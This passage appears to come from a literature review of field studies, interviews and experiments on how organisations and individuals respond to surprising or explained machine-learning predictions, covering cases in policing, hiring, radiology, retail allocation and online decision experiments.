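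The word "mistaken" implies that the foreign result was correct, but nobody in either project Passi and Jackson describe established whether a surprising result was right. Parth's question about the missing feature might have exposed a fault in the model, or Daniel might have been right. The study therefore supports the more modest claim that people sometimes doubt unfamiliar results and sometimes defend them. It doesn't show that either reaction was an error.

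The two projects also offer no clear case of a business team rejecting a result because it seemed foreign. Parth only asked a question, and AutoServe's team disliked the numbers and the lack of explanation. The clearest example of such a reaction comes from a data scientist, Max, who noticed that more than 50,000 applicants for loans meant for borrowers with poor credit earned over 5,000 dollars a month. This made no sense to him, so he assumed the data contained errors and wanted to fix them. Martin told him not to fix anything, and DeepNetwork's chief technology officer pointed out that people on good salaries can have large debts or a past bankruptcy.

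Their explanation is easy to believe, although Passi and Jackson do not mention anyone checking it. Leaving the records alone was also the safer choice, because the team could still investigate them later. Working alone, Max might have deleted or altered the records of 50,000 genuine applicants, and the model would have learned nothing about them. Domain experts often find a model's results strange, but here someone who knew mainly the data found an ordinary fact strange, and people with more experience of borrowers had to explain it.

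Passi and Jackson mention another project in which the results completely matched what the business already believed. The business team considered the model a failure because it "lacked business intelligence" and gave them "no new information". At DeltaTribe, a large overlap between the list and the analysts' beliefs had helped a model, so people seem to want results that are familiar enough to trust but that also contain something new.

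Rejecting the fully familiar model may have been a mistake. A company can use a model to learn what drives cancellations or to decide which customers to phone. It learns nothing about causes from a model that relies only on well-known features, but such a model may still combine those features better than any employee could and produce an excellent list of customers. The business team's complaint makes sense only if they wanted to learn about causes. Passi and Jackson also caution that a model can match expectations completely because its developers adjusted it until it did.

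### Whether the explanation won the pilot test

DeltaTribe's analysts received a partial explanation and agreed to a pilot, while AutoServe's team did not get the explanation they wanted and refused a pilot. The difference in explanation may not be why the two teams decided differently.

| | DeltaTribe, cancellations | AutoServe, car loans |
|---|---|---|
| What the business team received | A list of the most important features | Slides about the algorithm, with formulas |
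| Reported precision | About 20% and 30% | 76%, without the borderline leads |
| Who explained the results | The project manager and the director | The data scientist who built the model |
| Response to a pilot test | Agreed | Refused |

The team with the lower reported figure got its pilot, so the analysts were clearly not just choosing the higher figure. The people involved also cited explanation as a reason. DeltaTribe's analysts responded to the list within minutes, and Bart complained that nobody had told him how the model reached its results.

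However, the projects differed in other ways. DeltaTribe risked little more than wasted effort on customers who would have stayed anyway. AutoServe would have been experimenting on leads that dealers paid for, and its analyst worried that dealers who received bad leads would cancel. Martin and Daniel also had more experience than Max of presenting to business teams. And AutoServe's team had good reason to dislike the numbers, given what Max had deleted. Explanation probably helped, but nobody can tell how much from two projects with this many differences. To measure its effect, the same team would have to present the same results to some business teams with a feature list and to others without one.

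Even if the list did get the pilot approved, it didn't give the analysts much understanding. They recognised some of the features, and when Parth asked about one he could not find, he got a guess. This might be fine for the company, because the pilot was meant to test whether the predictions worked. But a list of familiar features could also get a bad model approved, and nobody would notice in a company that skipped the pilot.

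The study did not directly test the claim that models stay hard to understand even after people can see how they work. A feature importance list doesn't show how the features combine, and AutoServe's team saw even less of their model. Neither group ever saw their model's full rules, whereas a clerk using the old credit scorecard could see all of its rules. If they had, they might have found the rules just as strange, as Selbst and Barocas would expect, or Parth might have seen at once what had happened to his feature.

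### The observer as a colleague

Passi could sit in meetings that companies almost never open to researchers, and he understood the technical arguments. But people on the business side came to see him as one of the data scientists. When he interviewed them, some were reluctant to criticise, and said things like "your team did its best" or "maybe the problem is on our side". He had to remind them that he was doing research and would not pass on their comments. Some of their approval may therefore have been politeness, and the notes may understate how often business staff thought a strange result was wrong, although Bart does not seem to have held back.

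Passi and Jackson say the two projects are broadly representative of many others they saw at DeepNetwork. They expect things to differ elsewhere, for example where data scientists have more to lose if a project fails, or where someone else has the final word. Two later papers cannot confirm that the findings apply to other companies, because they seem to draw on the same one. Passi and Barocas used the same fieldwork, and *Making data science systems work* (Passi and Sengers, 2020) draws on six months with a corporate data science team, apparently this one.

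## Field studies and interviews in other organisations

Researchers have also observed or interviewed people who work with models in a police force, a multinational employer, a hospital and several dozen other companies and public bodies. Here too, people dismissed some surprising results and welcomed others. But they seldom faced the problem Selbst and Barocas describe, in which people can read a rule and still make no sense of it. More often, nobody had shown them the rule, or they objected to a result for reasons that had little to do with how the model worked.

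The observation took place between 2016 and 2019, and most of the interviews date from about the same time, so they describe how organisations handled predictive models before language models reached most offices.

### Police officers who had to supply the reasons themselves

Data scientists at the Dutch national police built the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when burglaries, robberies and other common crimes will happen. In *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) follows its predictions through a police station in a large city. The fieldwork lasted 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, and included 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews.

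The system divides the country into small squares and describes each with 47 variables, such as the average house price, the number of one-parent households and the time since the last burglary. It combines them with logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_{47}x_{47}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a certain crime, the $x$s are the variables and the $b$s are weights the system learns from past crimes. A map then shows the riskiest squares, with darker colours for higher risk.

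Police managers, who decide where to send patrols, rarely looked at the map. One told a colleague, "You lost me at http." Intelligence officers, back-office staff who had until then searched databases for other police, were given the job of passing on the predictions. After a trial in five cities, evaluators from the police academy recommended that these officers also update the predictions (for example, after the arrest of a burglar), add details such as the usual method of breaking in, and explain why a crime was likely. Explaining why a crime was likely meant finding causes in the world, which is much harder than describing the model, and the officers had only the map to start from. A data scientist said the officers did not need to interpret "model parameters or any kind of technical stuff".

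At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction. To list one week's predictions, they had to choose a time slot from a menu 168 times. The managers found the lists too long and vague to use. The data scientists then asked for more context. One suggested that an officer might connect a burglary prediction with local drug users and houses with poor locks. So the officers asked local police about locks, street lighting and residents, and searched their databases for suspects. If the map predicted the same crime in the same place for weeks, one officer checked whether a known suspect was active there and could then add a name and a photograph.

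This procedure probably favoured predictions that the police could have made without the system. An officer could easily think of a plausible explanation for a street with a known burglar, but would have had little to say about a quiet street unexpectedly marked red on the map, so the most informative predictions were the hardest to pass on.

The officers also asked which variables were behind each prediction. One of them, Wendy, said that even the top three would help. But they still had to guess, and eventually began replacing the predictions with their own figures, such as a recent rise in pickpocketing. According to Wendy, managers always followed the officers' recommendations. The police may therefore have believed they were acting on an algorithm when they were acting on a trend an officer had noticed in a database. To find out whether the officers' substitutions were an improvement,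 the police would have had to compare both sets of predictions with the crimes that followed.

Waardenburg writes that the size of the dataset and the number of predictions made the system opaque in practice, even to the data scientists. This seems too pessimistic for a logistic regression. A program only has to compare each term in the formula with its value in an average square to find the three variables that contributed most to a square being red. Suppose recent burglaries have a weight of 0.5, and this square has had three of them against an average of 0.1. They add 0.5 × 2.9 = 1.45 to the sum, which multiplies the odds of a burglary by about 4.3. The program would do the same for the other 46 variables and print the three largest results. The officers didn't know why a square was red mainly because nobody had built this into the map.

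A list of the top three variables would not have told the officers why a burglar might choose that street, though, and it could have confused them in new ways. The variables include the numbers of male and female inhabitants, which are nearly equal in most places. As with the software company's logins and minutes, training could easily give one a positive weight and the other a negative one. An officer might then read that men attract burglars and women deter them, when only the total number of inhabitants mattered. Nobody at the station saw the rules, so they had no chance to question one like this.

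People who ran projects like this described the work more favourably. In late 2016 Michael Veale interviewed 27 people, mostly civil servants and contractors, about machine learning in public bodies in five countries. His paper *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017) quotes the leader of another crime-mapping project, which divided the work in much the same way. The leader said that local intelligence officers might know that the council had just changed all the locks in a building that the map showed as high-risk. That is an excellent reason to overrule the model, because its data doesn't yet include the new locks. A developer on the project was more cautious, and warned that in some precincts the person who checked the maps might not be qualified to do it. Neither of them mentioned officers inventing reasons or quietly substituting their own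 figures, which Waardenburg saw from the next desk, but a project leader might well not know about it.

### A hiring system that managers welcomed and then disputed

*Hiring Algorithms* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) draws on 726 hours of observation and 50 formal and informal interviews over seven months at a multinational company with almost 200,000 employees. The company receives more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee places in Europe. In September 2018 it began screening applicants with an outside vendor's system. Applicants played computer games meant to measure traits such as assertiveness, and the system scored how closely their traits matched those of the company's best performers.

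Before the launch, the human resources (HR) team had asked more than 350 trainee candidates and 40 top performers to complete the assessments. The results showed that the company's assessors tended to choose extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR team presented this at every final selection panel as proof of bias, and senior managers were impressed. One said it gave "interesting insights, to challenge our own biases".

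People here fairly clearly welcomed a surprising result as a discovery. It surprised the managers more than the HR team, which had bought the system because it already thought assessors were biased. Neither group seems to have asked what else could produce the pattern, and one possible explanation matters a lot for the system.

Suppose assessors mark applicants for ability and extraversion, and hire anyone whose marks add up to at least 12. Among people who only just get in, an introvert with 4 for extraversion must have 8 for ability, while an extravert with 8 needs only 4. If performance equals ability plus half of extraversion, the introvert performs at 10 and the extravert at 8, so the top performers are introverts even though extraversion helps everyone. HR would be right that the assessors cared too much about extraversion. But a system that scores applicants by how closely they resemble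 the top performers would rank someone with 8 for ability and 4 for extraversion above someone with 8 for both, who would perform at 12. The asthma rule has a similar problem, because in both cases the system learns from people whom an earlier decision has already filtered.

Managers became less enthusiastic once the system rejected people they wanted. A sales manager was furious that he could not hire his own intern, who had scored 30%. The intern joked that he apparently couldn't concentrate and admitted that this was "kind of true", but he had done the job well. The manager thought human assessment should take priority. He was probably right in this case, because watching someone work for months should reveal more than a few games, although he may also have liked the intern. Other managers worried that the company would keep hiring the same kind of person, and some began to judge candidates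 on skills the system did not measure.

These objections weren't due to a lack of explanation. HR showed senior managers word clouds of each candidate's main traits and suggested questions to ask about them. The sales manager understood what the score was supposed to mean but thought it was wrong about someone he knew.

In spring 2019 the HR and data teams discovered that assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager wondered whether the system worked, while the data team's manager questioned the assessors. "It can be one or the other failing," the HR manager said. Either was possible, but the disagreement alone was poor evidence against the system. The company had bought the system because it thought assessors were choosing the wrong people, so a working system should sometimes have disagreed with them.

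The company could have learned more from a mistake that upset the data team. Some recruiters did not use the algorithm at first, so one group of applicants went through to the next stage whatever their scores. This group was an accidental hold-out set, since some low scorers in it would still get jobs, though the head of the data team considered the data contaminated. Comparing the hires' later performance with their scores would give the company some evidence about people the system would normally have screened out. The group may have been too small or unusual to settle much, and one low scorer turned down a job offer.

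Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, in *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), study the developers' side of such a project over two years. The developers initially wanted to get domain experts "out the loop", so that the system could learn from data alone what makes a good employee. They went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and eventually combined the two approaches. The authors attribute this to mutual learning, in which working on the system made both groups think about how they knew what they knew. This is encouraging, but a compromise between developers and experts does not necessarily choose better employees than either group would alone. The two papers may also describe the same company. Van den Broek's dissertation on hiring technology, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), is based on three years with one vendor and its main client,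 so it would be unwise to count all this as evidence from several organisations.

### A hospital where the correct answers were uncertain

From January to November 2019, Sarah Lebovitz observed how the radiology department of a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools. The 23 managers she studied were mostly practising radiologists, so they had expertise in the field as well as responsibility for deciding what to adopt. All five tools had done very well on standard measures of accuracy but disappointed the hospital in pilot tests. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), trace the problem to the labels, the answers that developers had treated as correct when they trained and tested the tools.

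One tool estimated a child's skeletal age from an x-ray of the hand, which helps doctors manage growth disorders. Radiologists estimate it by finding the closest match in an atlas of x-rays. But hospitals use different atlases, radiologists disagree, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. No further test can establish the true value, so a tool that reproduces the radiologists' labels perfectly has been shown to match their judgement, but not to be correct.

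The advertised accuracy figure can be misleading because it measures agreement with labels that may be wrong. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers that agree with the labels 95% of the time, and the labels are right 85% of the time. The tool is then right at most 90% of the time, if it disagrees only with wrong labels, and as little as 80% of the time, if it disagrees only with correct ones. A held-out test would not reveal the gap between these figures and the advertised 95%, because the same kind of expert labelled the test data.

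Radiologists cope with uncertainty in ways that a label doesn't record. When they read a mammogram, they combine several sources of medical information and may order an ultrasound or a biopsy if they are unsure, whereas the hospital's breast cancer tool received a single mammogram. Lebovitz and her co-authors call the radiologists' practices "know-how", as opposed to the "know-what" in the labels. They think managers understood the tools' risks and benefits much better after seeing the difference.

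The tools were neural networks and hard to follow, but the managers would have made the same main discovery if every tool had been a short list of rules. A radiologist who disagrees with a model normally has to consider that either of them could be wrong. Here the standard by which the model had seemed accurate could be wrong too, and no explanation of the model would have shown that.

### Results that contradict what managers believe

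Interviews provide clearer reports of people rejecting a result because it did not fit their beliefs. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mainly from startups and other organisations with few resources. The head of analytics at a small property company said that some colleagues already had "a narrative in their head" and wanted nothing to do with analytics that did not support it. Disputes with business teams often needed an outside mediator. Four interviewees saw strong intuition in managers or clients as a warning sign, and one consultancy turned down clients who knew little about data or technology.

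Li, Namvar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 experts and users for *Machine Learning Based Decision-Making* and analysed the interviews with Weick's theory of sensemaking. An analytics director in government said that a model that contradicts decision-makers' long-held positions has to be "very plausible and easy-to-understand". A surprising result does call for better evidence, but a presenter can make a false result plausible and easy to understand, and a true one may be neither. Li and colleagues also heard that some managers who relied on intuition looked to models to justify what they already thought.

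Many of the quotations in these interviews are about business reports and dashboards in general, and a manager who ignores a dashboard may treat a machine-learning model differently. Some of the interviews may also be much older than the paper, since one interviewee mentions executives reading reports on a mini iPad at the golf course as a sign of the times.

Veale interviewed a modeller in a national justice ministry about a system for allocating prison courses. The modeller said that when a system leaves room for professional judgement, staff may follow it only if it agrees with their intuition. If staff did this consistently, the system would never change who got a course, and could only make them more confident in what they were going to do anyway. However, this was a modeller's concern about what can happen, and Veale did not observe the prison staff.

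Most of these stories come from people who build or sell models, and they tend to see users who object to a result as stubborn. Those users may have a point. In Li and colleagues' study, a manager in medical imaging recalled users who insisted that the data were wrong. They agreed with him after he told them that they were asking the wrong question and showed them which boxes to tick. The data were fine, but the users were right that the figures did not answer the question they had in mind.

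In other cases nobody can tell who is right. Managers at a shopping company told their data team that customers look at wedding dresses, then honeymoons, then things for children, but the team could not find this sequence in the data. An employee told Hopkins and Booth that the sequence might be less common than the managers believed, but also that the team lacked the labelled data to check its predictions.

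### How developers decide who is mistaken

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, 17 of whom were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. When a model and a person disagreed, developers tended to rely on their own sense of the right answer to decide which was wrong. One consultant used the word "superstition" for a client's belief about the business that the data might not support, but conceded that most of what clients believe is true.

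Some developers had better methods than relying on their own opinion. The head of machine learning at an internet company turned users' beliefs into constraints on the model. In a model of law-school applications, for example, she could guarantee that a higher admission-test score would never count against an applicant. If such a constraint made the model much less accurate, she took this as a sign that the belief behind it might be wrong.

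Forbidding a model from using a strange rule is a good way to test whether the rule improves accuracy. At the company that sells bookkeeping software, the developers would have seen accuracy drop and learned that the rule about seasonal traffic was useful. But the test can't show that a rule is safe. Forbidding the pneumonia model from treating asthma as a good sign would also have lowered its accuracy on the hospital's records. The head of machine learning added that her team had no good tools for finding out why a constraint failed.

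Another interviewee paid attention to the size of the disagreement. He thought an expert who forecasts demand may be somewhat off because of one bad assumption, while a model with no concept of demand can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Like Twyman's law, this check helps people catch absurd numbers, but not a rule like the one about asthma, which changes the prediction by an amount that looks ordinary.

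In one of Veale's examples, a police force had investigated few cases of human trafficking until someone in intelligence received a tip and looked into car washes. A model trained on the resulting records then predicted trafficking almost exclusively at car washes. The modeller knew that the police had hardly looked anywhere else, and said that the force had in effect built a model that finds car washes. Someone who saw only the predictions, and didn't know where the data came from, might have thought that the model had discovered how traffickers operate. The modeller also found this loop hard to explain to senior officers, although it takes only a few sentences to describe. The difficulty may be that senior officers see a map of predicted crimes and have no reason to ask how the force collected its records.

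### Explanations that leave out the surprises

Developers often choose what users see, and they have reasons to remove whatever looks odd. A data scientist who built models for hospitals told Hong and colleagues that a list of the ten most important features didn't help doctors. The doctors had named five things they always look at, so the explanation had to include those five. This makes sense for a busy doctor who needs to know what she can treat. But if the model also relied on something like skin cancer, this display would leave it out, and the doctor would find the explanation sensible because the developers had built it around what she already believed.

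The consultant who spoke of superstition wanted to show clients the opposite. He found that the most important features are usually banal, while those that are new to the business and that it might be able to influence tend to rank fifth or sixth. Learning about these features might give clients more than a better forecast, but what they learn might also be an accident of training.

A tax agency in Veale's study deliberately withheld explanations from its auditors. It told them what the model was predicting, such as bankruptcy within six months, but not which indicators had led it to flag a particular business. The agency's analytics lead feared that auditors would investigate those indicators and ignore the model's output. The auditors' findings also became the data for the next model, so if they searched only where the old indicators pointed, the new model would learn that those indicators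 were important. Veale notes that most such worries about gaming were precautions and did not come from experience, but this agency had a coherent reason for opacity that was unrelated to complexity or trade secrets.

People can also object to a model's recommendation without caring how the model works. A police force used machine learning to tell helicopter pilots and motorcycle officers where to go. The pilots disliked it because they were used to deciding for themselves whether to turn left or right. The motorcycle officers went from one high-risk area to the next, caught criminals and told the project's leader that this was why they had joined the police. The two groups did different work, which limits the comparison. Still, a better explanation would probably not have won over the pilots, because they objected to losing control.

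### What people ask for and what they do

Nearly everyone Hong and colleagues interviewed brought up the need for trust in models, and many thought explanations were essential to it. A data scientist working on intensive care predicted that doctors would never want to use a model that nobody had explained to them. This may be true of doctors, but the Dutch police managers acted on recommendations every week without knowing what they were based on. They relied on the intelligence officers, whom they knew and who could answer questions about the neighbourhood. People in organisations accept many things because a colleague vouches for them, and an interview about explanations is likely to make that seem less important than it is.

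The intelligence officers were the ones who pressed for reasons, and they had to write something for their managers. Similarly, a data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that sales representatives were often keener than customers to know why the bank had refused a loan. The representatives wanted to lend more and hoped the reason would show them how to turn a refusal into an approval. So people's need for an explanation seems to depend a lot on whether they have to justify the result to someone else or hope to change it, neither of which requires them to find out whether the model's rule is true.

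Some requests for explanation may be requests for reassurance. A few of Hong and colleagues' interviewees implied that simply including an explanation was comforting, because it showed that the developers had been careful. One consultancy in Hopkins and Booth's study tried to increase its customers' trust with Shapley values, but found that the customers did not know how to interpret them. Another company tried LIME and feature importance and decided that neither helped its users. Several practitioners preferred to feed a model different inputs and see what came out. This is a reasonable way to learn how a model behaves and could reveal a strange rule, but it would not explain why the rule should hold.

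Each of the three field studies observed mainly one organisation or department, and a researcher who spends years with one group may come to share its point of view. Interviews cover many more organisations, but they mostly record what developers remember about other people's reactions. In both kinds of study, people judged results by what they already knew and looked for reasons they could pass on. Only the interviews include accounts of people refusing a result because it contradicted their beliefs, and those accounts rarely include the result itself or evidence of whether it was right.

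None of these researchers tried to separate the difficulty of following a model from the difficulty of believing its rules, and their settings mix both with many other factors. The intelligence officers could not see the rules, the sales manager trusted his own experience of the intern, and the radiologists had labels they could not rely on. To separate the two difficulties, an organisation would have to give some staff a model with a familiar rule and others an equally accurate model with a strange one, and show the rule to only half of each group. If staff who saw the strange rule used the model as readily as staff who saw the familiar one, opacity would have been the main obstacle. If they avoided it even though they could read the rule and knew how accurate the model was, the problem would be the one that Selbst and Barocas describe.

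## Experiments on people who receive explained predictions

Few experiments on explained predictions have used this design. Researchers usually vary the explanation without controlling how strange the result is. Their findings seem to contradict one another. Experienced staff at a fashion company overruled a formula they could read, while people in an online experiment accepted suggestions they could not explain. Passi and Jackson reported both reactions at a single company, and the experiments give some idea of when to expect each.

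### Stock allocators who overruled a simple formula

Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators to decide how many units of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that advised the allocators. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, both algorithms gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

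Suppose the simple formula gives last week's sales a weight of 50%, the week before 30% and the week before that 20%. A shop that sold 10, 6 and 4 handbags in those weeks would get a recommendation of 7.6, or about 8. An allocator who had planned to send 5 can see that last week's 10 raised the number. She may remember that a tour group came in that week, decide that the 10 was a fluke, and send 5 after all. If the machine-learning model recommends 8, she can't see how it reached that number, so she can't check its reasoning against what she knows about the shop.

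The allocators accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often than the simple formula's and got better results with it, although the two models performed about equally well. When they overruled the simple formula, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money. DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them allocators. The allocators had made up stories about how the formula got from its inputs to its recommendation, and they changed the recommendation because of these stories. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the allocators understood the process less well than they believed.

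The two algorithms also differed in ways other than readability. Colleagues whom the allocators respected had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and the interviews suggest that this made its advice easier to accept. Brown reports that the researchers attribute the result to the combination of the colleagues' involvement and the allocators' inability to question the model. The simple formula also left out promotions, so an allocator who overruled it in the week before a sale had a good reason. Such cases could explain some of the difference in acceptance, but not all of it, since overruling made the results worse on average.

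The formula assumes only that products that sold well recently will keep selling, which nobody would find strange. The allocators objected to its recommendations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a readable rule can help people find reasons to reject a surprising result, at least when they are very uncertain about what will happen. It doesn't show how the allocators would have treated a rule that made no sense to them. They might have rejected it at once or found it as hard to argue against as the machine-learning model.

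### Puzzle solvers whose method had just failed

In three studies in *Sensemaking and AI* (di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026), people accepted more of what surprised them. In the first, employed graduates solved four number puzzles online. The first two puzzles had obvious answers and taught people to expect sequences that keep rising. The third worked the same way, but the researchers told half of the participants that their answer was wrong, whatever they had answered. The researchers did this to shake the participants' "frame", the paper's term for the expectations they used to make sense of the task.

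The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, ?, 28, ?. Most people would add 8 each time and answer 20 and 36. Half of the participants could see a suggestion from an AI tool that had supposedly been right 70% of the time in earlier tests. It suggested 40 and 36 without giving reasons. These numbers fit a pattern, because 4 + 36 and 12 + 28 both make 40, but nobody in the group without the suggestion found it.

The analysis covers 193 people, of whom 93 saw the suggestion. Of the 52 who had just heard that they were wrong, 20 accepted it (38%), compared with 7 of the 41 who had heard that they were right (17%). Only 3 of the 27 who accepted the suggested answer could explain it. Another 22 of those who had heard that they were right dismissed the suggestion with little or no thought, compared with 9 of those who had heard that they were wrong. Di Prisco and Dello Russo left out 39 people who chose not to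 look at the suggestion, so the study probably understates how often people reject such advice.

Accepting the suggestion without understanding it could be reasonable. Someone who is 90% sure of her own method should keep her answer when a tool that is right 70% of the time disagrees. If she has just heard that her method failed, she may be only 60% sure of it and should then switch. The false feedback gave people a reason to trust themselves less, and many seem to have responded sensibly, although most still refused the suggestion.

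In the second study, 50 management students solved the same puzzles while thinking aloud. Those who had heard that they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Eleven students accepted the suggestion, and seven of them spent all their remaining time trying to justify it and never looked for their own answer. One said, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution".

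The third study is the most relevant to counter-intuitive results because it varied how surprising the suggestion was. All participants first heard that their third answer was wrong. Each then received no suggestion, a suggestion that fitted the rising patterns, the same odd suggestion as before, or a version of the odd suggestion altered so that it no longer followed a pattern. The acceptance figures again follow from the paper's odds ratios.

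| Suggestion for the fourth puzzle | Accepted | Accepted and could explain it | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% | 75 seconds |
| 16 and 44, which fits the earlier patterns | 19 of 40 | 14 | 90% | 88 seconds |
| 40 and 36, which is odd but has a pattern | 10 of 43 | 2 | 100% | 107 seconds |
| 48 and 36, which is odd and has no pattern | 12 of 40 | 0 | 65% | 118 seconds |

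People accepted the odd suggestions less often than the familiar one. But they accepted the odd suggestion without a pattern about as often as the one with a pattern, so they apparently couldn't tell a strange but valid answer from nonsense. The nonsense suggestion did harm, since about a third of the people who saw it gave a wrong answer. Di Prisco and Dello Russo also conclude that wrong suggestions lead to more blind acceptance than others. That is less certain, because 12 of 40 people blindly accepted the nonsense suggestion and 8 of 43 the valid odd one, a difference that could easily be chance. The study may also overstate how persuasive the familiar suggestion was, because it counted any matching answer as acceptance and some people could have found 16 and 44 themselves.

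Solving a number puzzle is very different from working in a hospital or a bank. A person can check a proposed pattern in seconds, but a doctor cannot find out that quickly whether skin cancer affects the risk from pneumonia. If people struggle to identify nonsense in a puzzle, they will probably not find it easier at work, though they usually have more time there and can ask a colleague.

### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

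People who want models to be transparent usually hope that users will follow the model more closely when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both hopes in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its inputs and prediction. The predictions were the same in each case, so only the presentation differed.

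People who saw the formula with two features were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake, for example about a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the formula gave them too much to take in. Someone busy working through the formula may not notice that three bathrooms is unusual for a small flat.

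This result weakens the hope that people will use their intuition to catch a model's errors. People know that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom flat, but the formula seems to have distracted them from using that knowledge. The allocators at Tapestry, however, used their knowledge too freely when they could read the formula. They knew their products and could readily come up with stories about them, while most people online know little about New York property and may have had no reason to doubt a formula that looked sensible.

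Later experiments support the first of these findings fairly well. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports that making a model interpretable produced no robust gain in trust, while telling people how the predictions turned out had a larger and more reliable effect. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* improves on the older design by accounting for people's prior beliefs and calculating how far a rational person would follow the model. Without that calculation, a researcher cannot tell whether someone who follows a model is being gullible or sensible. Interpretable models sometimes led people to rely on them too much, and the extent of this overreliance varied by model.

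In 2023 Valerie Chen and colleagues studied how people use their intuition when a prediction comes with an explanation. They asked participants to think aloud, and distinguished intuitions about the right answer, about which features should matter, and about what an AI system is likely to get wrong. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, summarise the results of one of the tasks, in which people predicted incomes. Examples of similar cases made people more accurate when the AI was right, while lists of the important features tended to make people follow the AI when it was wrong.

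A likely reason is that such a list can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong. If a model overestimates someone's income because of her degree and long hours, people expect both features to matter, so their intuition about features doesn't make them suspicious. A strange feature would make them suspicious whether the prediction was right or wrong. People who use this intuition to decide when to overrule a model will therefore catch some artefacts, but they will also reject some discoveries and miss every mistake that rests on familiar features.

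Cau and Spano ran a larger comparison, in which 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. Some had no help, some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. People who saw feature-based explanations were no more accurate than those given other kinds of help. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, mainly because people followed the AI more often when it was right, even though participants found these explanations harder to understand. An organisation that picks the explanation its staff find clearest might therefore pick a less useful one.

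Small differences in format can matter too. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices. One group saw counterfactuals with ranges, such as that a house would be worth more with a floor area of 110 to 130 square metres. Other groups saw counterfactuals with single values, feature importance scores or no explanation. Only the group with ranges made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations, and only that group was significantly more willing to let the AI answer for them. Röber and colleagues call the ranges clearly superior, but the groups with explanations did not differ significantly from one another. None of the explanations helped people predict the AI's output for a new house.

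When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, the explanations stopped making a difference. All four groups then let the AI answer in most cases, presumably because they knew they were missing information.

### Explanations that people read or never asked for

A short explanation may change very little for people who are used to making the decision themselves. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. Each participant wore eye-tracking glasses and judged six suggestions with a brief reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

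With explanations, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, and the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. But they accepted an average of 4.50 out of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident either way. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a suggestion. The result is still believable, because a ward manager can already see that a shift has too many nurses, and the explanation added little to that.

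Staff who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions. This fits the puzzle experiments, in which people whose method had worked were quicker to dismiss the AI. However, the staff rated their confidence after deciding, so rejecting the suggestions may have made them feel confident. The suggestions were also not especially counter-intuitive, so the study is better evidence of how people treat routine advice than of how they treat surprising advice.

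In the conceptual paper *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) argue that when non-experts ask why an AI system did something, they have usually expected it to do something else. An experiment by Tracy Jenkin and colleagues suggests that many people do not ask for an explanation even when advice surprises them. In the experiment, which the Smith School of Business describes in *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played hosts renting out a flat. They learned that similar flats had rented for between 110 and 170 dollars a night and chose a price. A human or an AI adviser then recommended lowering or raising it.

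Every recommendation would have increased the expected income. For example, a flat at 160 dollars with a 50% chance of renting brings in 80 dollars on average, while the same flat at 140 dollars with a 70% chance brings in 98. Even so, students were significantly less likely to accept advice to cut the price than advice to raise it. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, because people feel a drop in price more strongly than a better chance of finding a guest. Only half of the students asked for an explanation, and students asked the AI for one less often than they asked the human adviser. Many of those who asked kept their original price.

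So people can reject a counter-intuitive recommendation because it feels like a loss, and may then have little interest in the reasons for it. A bank that asked its loan officers to accept customers they had always refused might meet the same resistance, however well it explained the model.

### What people add to an explanation

People who read an explanation can form new beliefs about the world as well as about the model. In 2023 Kevin Bauer and colleagues tested this on laypeople who played an investment game and property professionals who estimated prices for German flats. Participants made decisions without predictions, with unexplained predictions, or with predictions and an explanation of how each feature had affected them. The explanations changed how much weight people gave to different information, and the changes carried over to related decisions.

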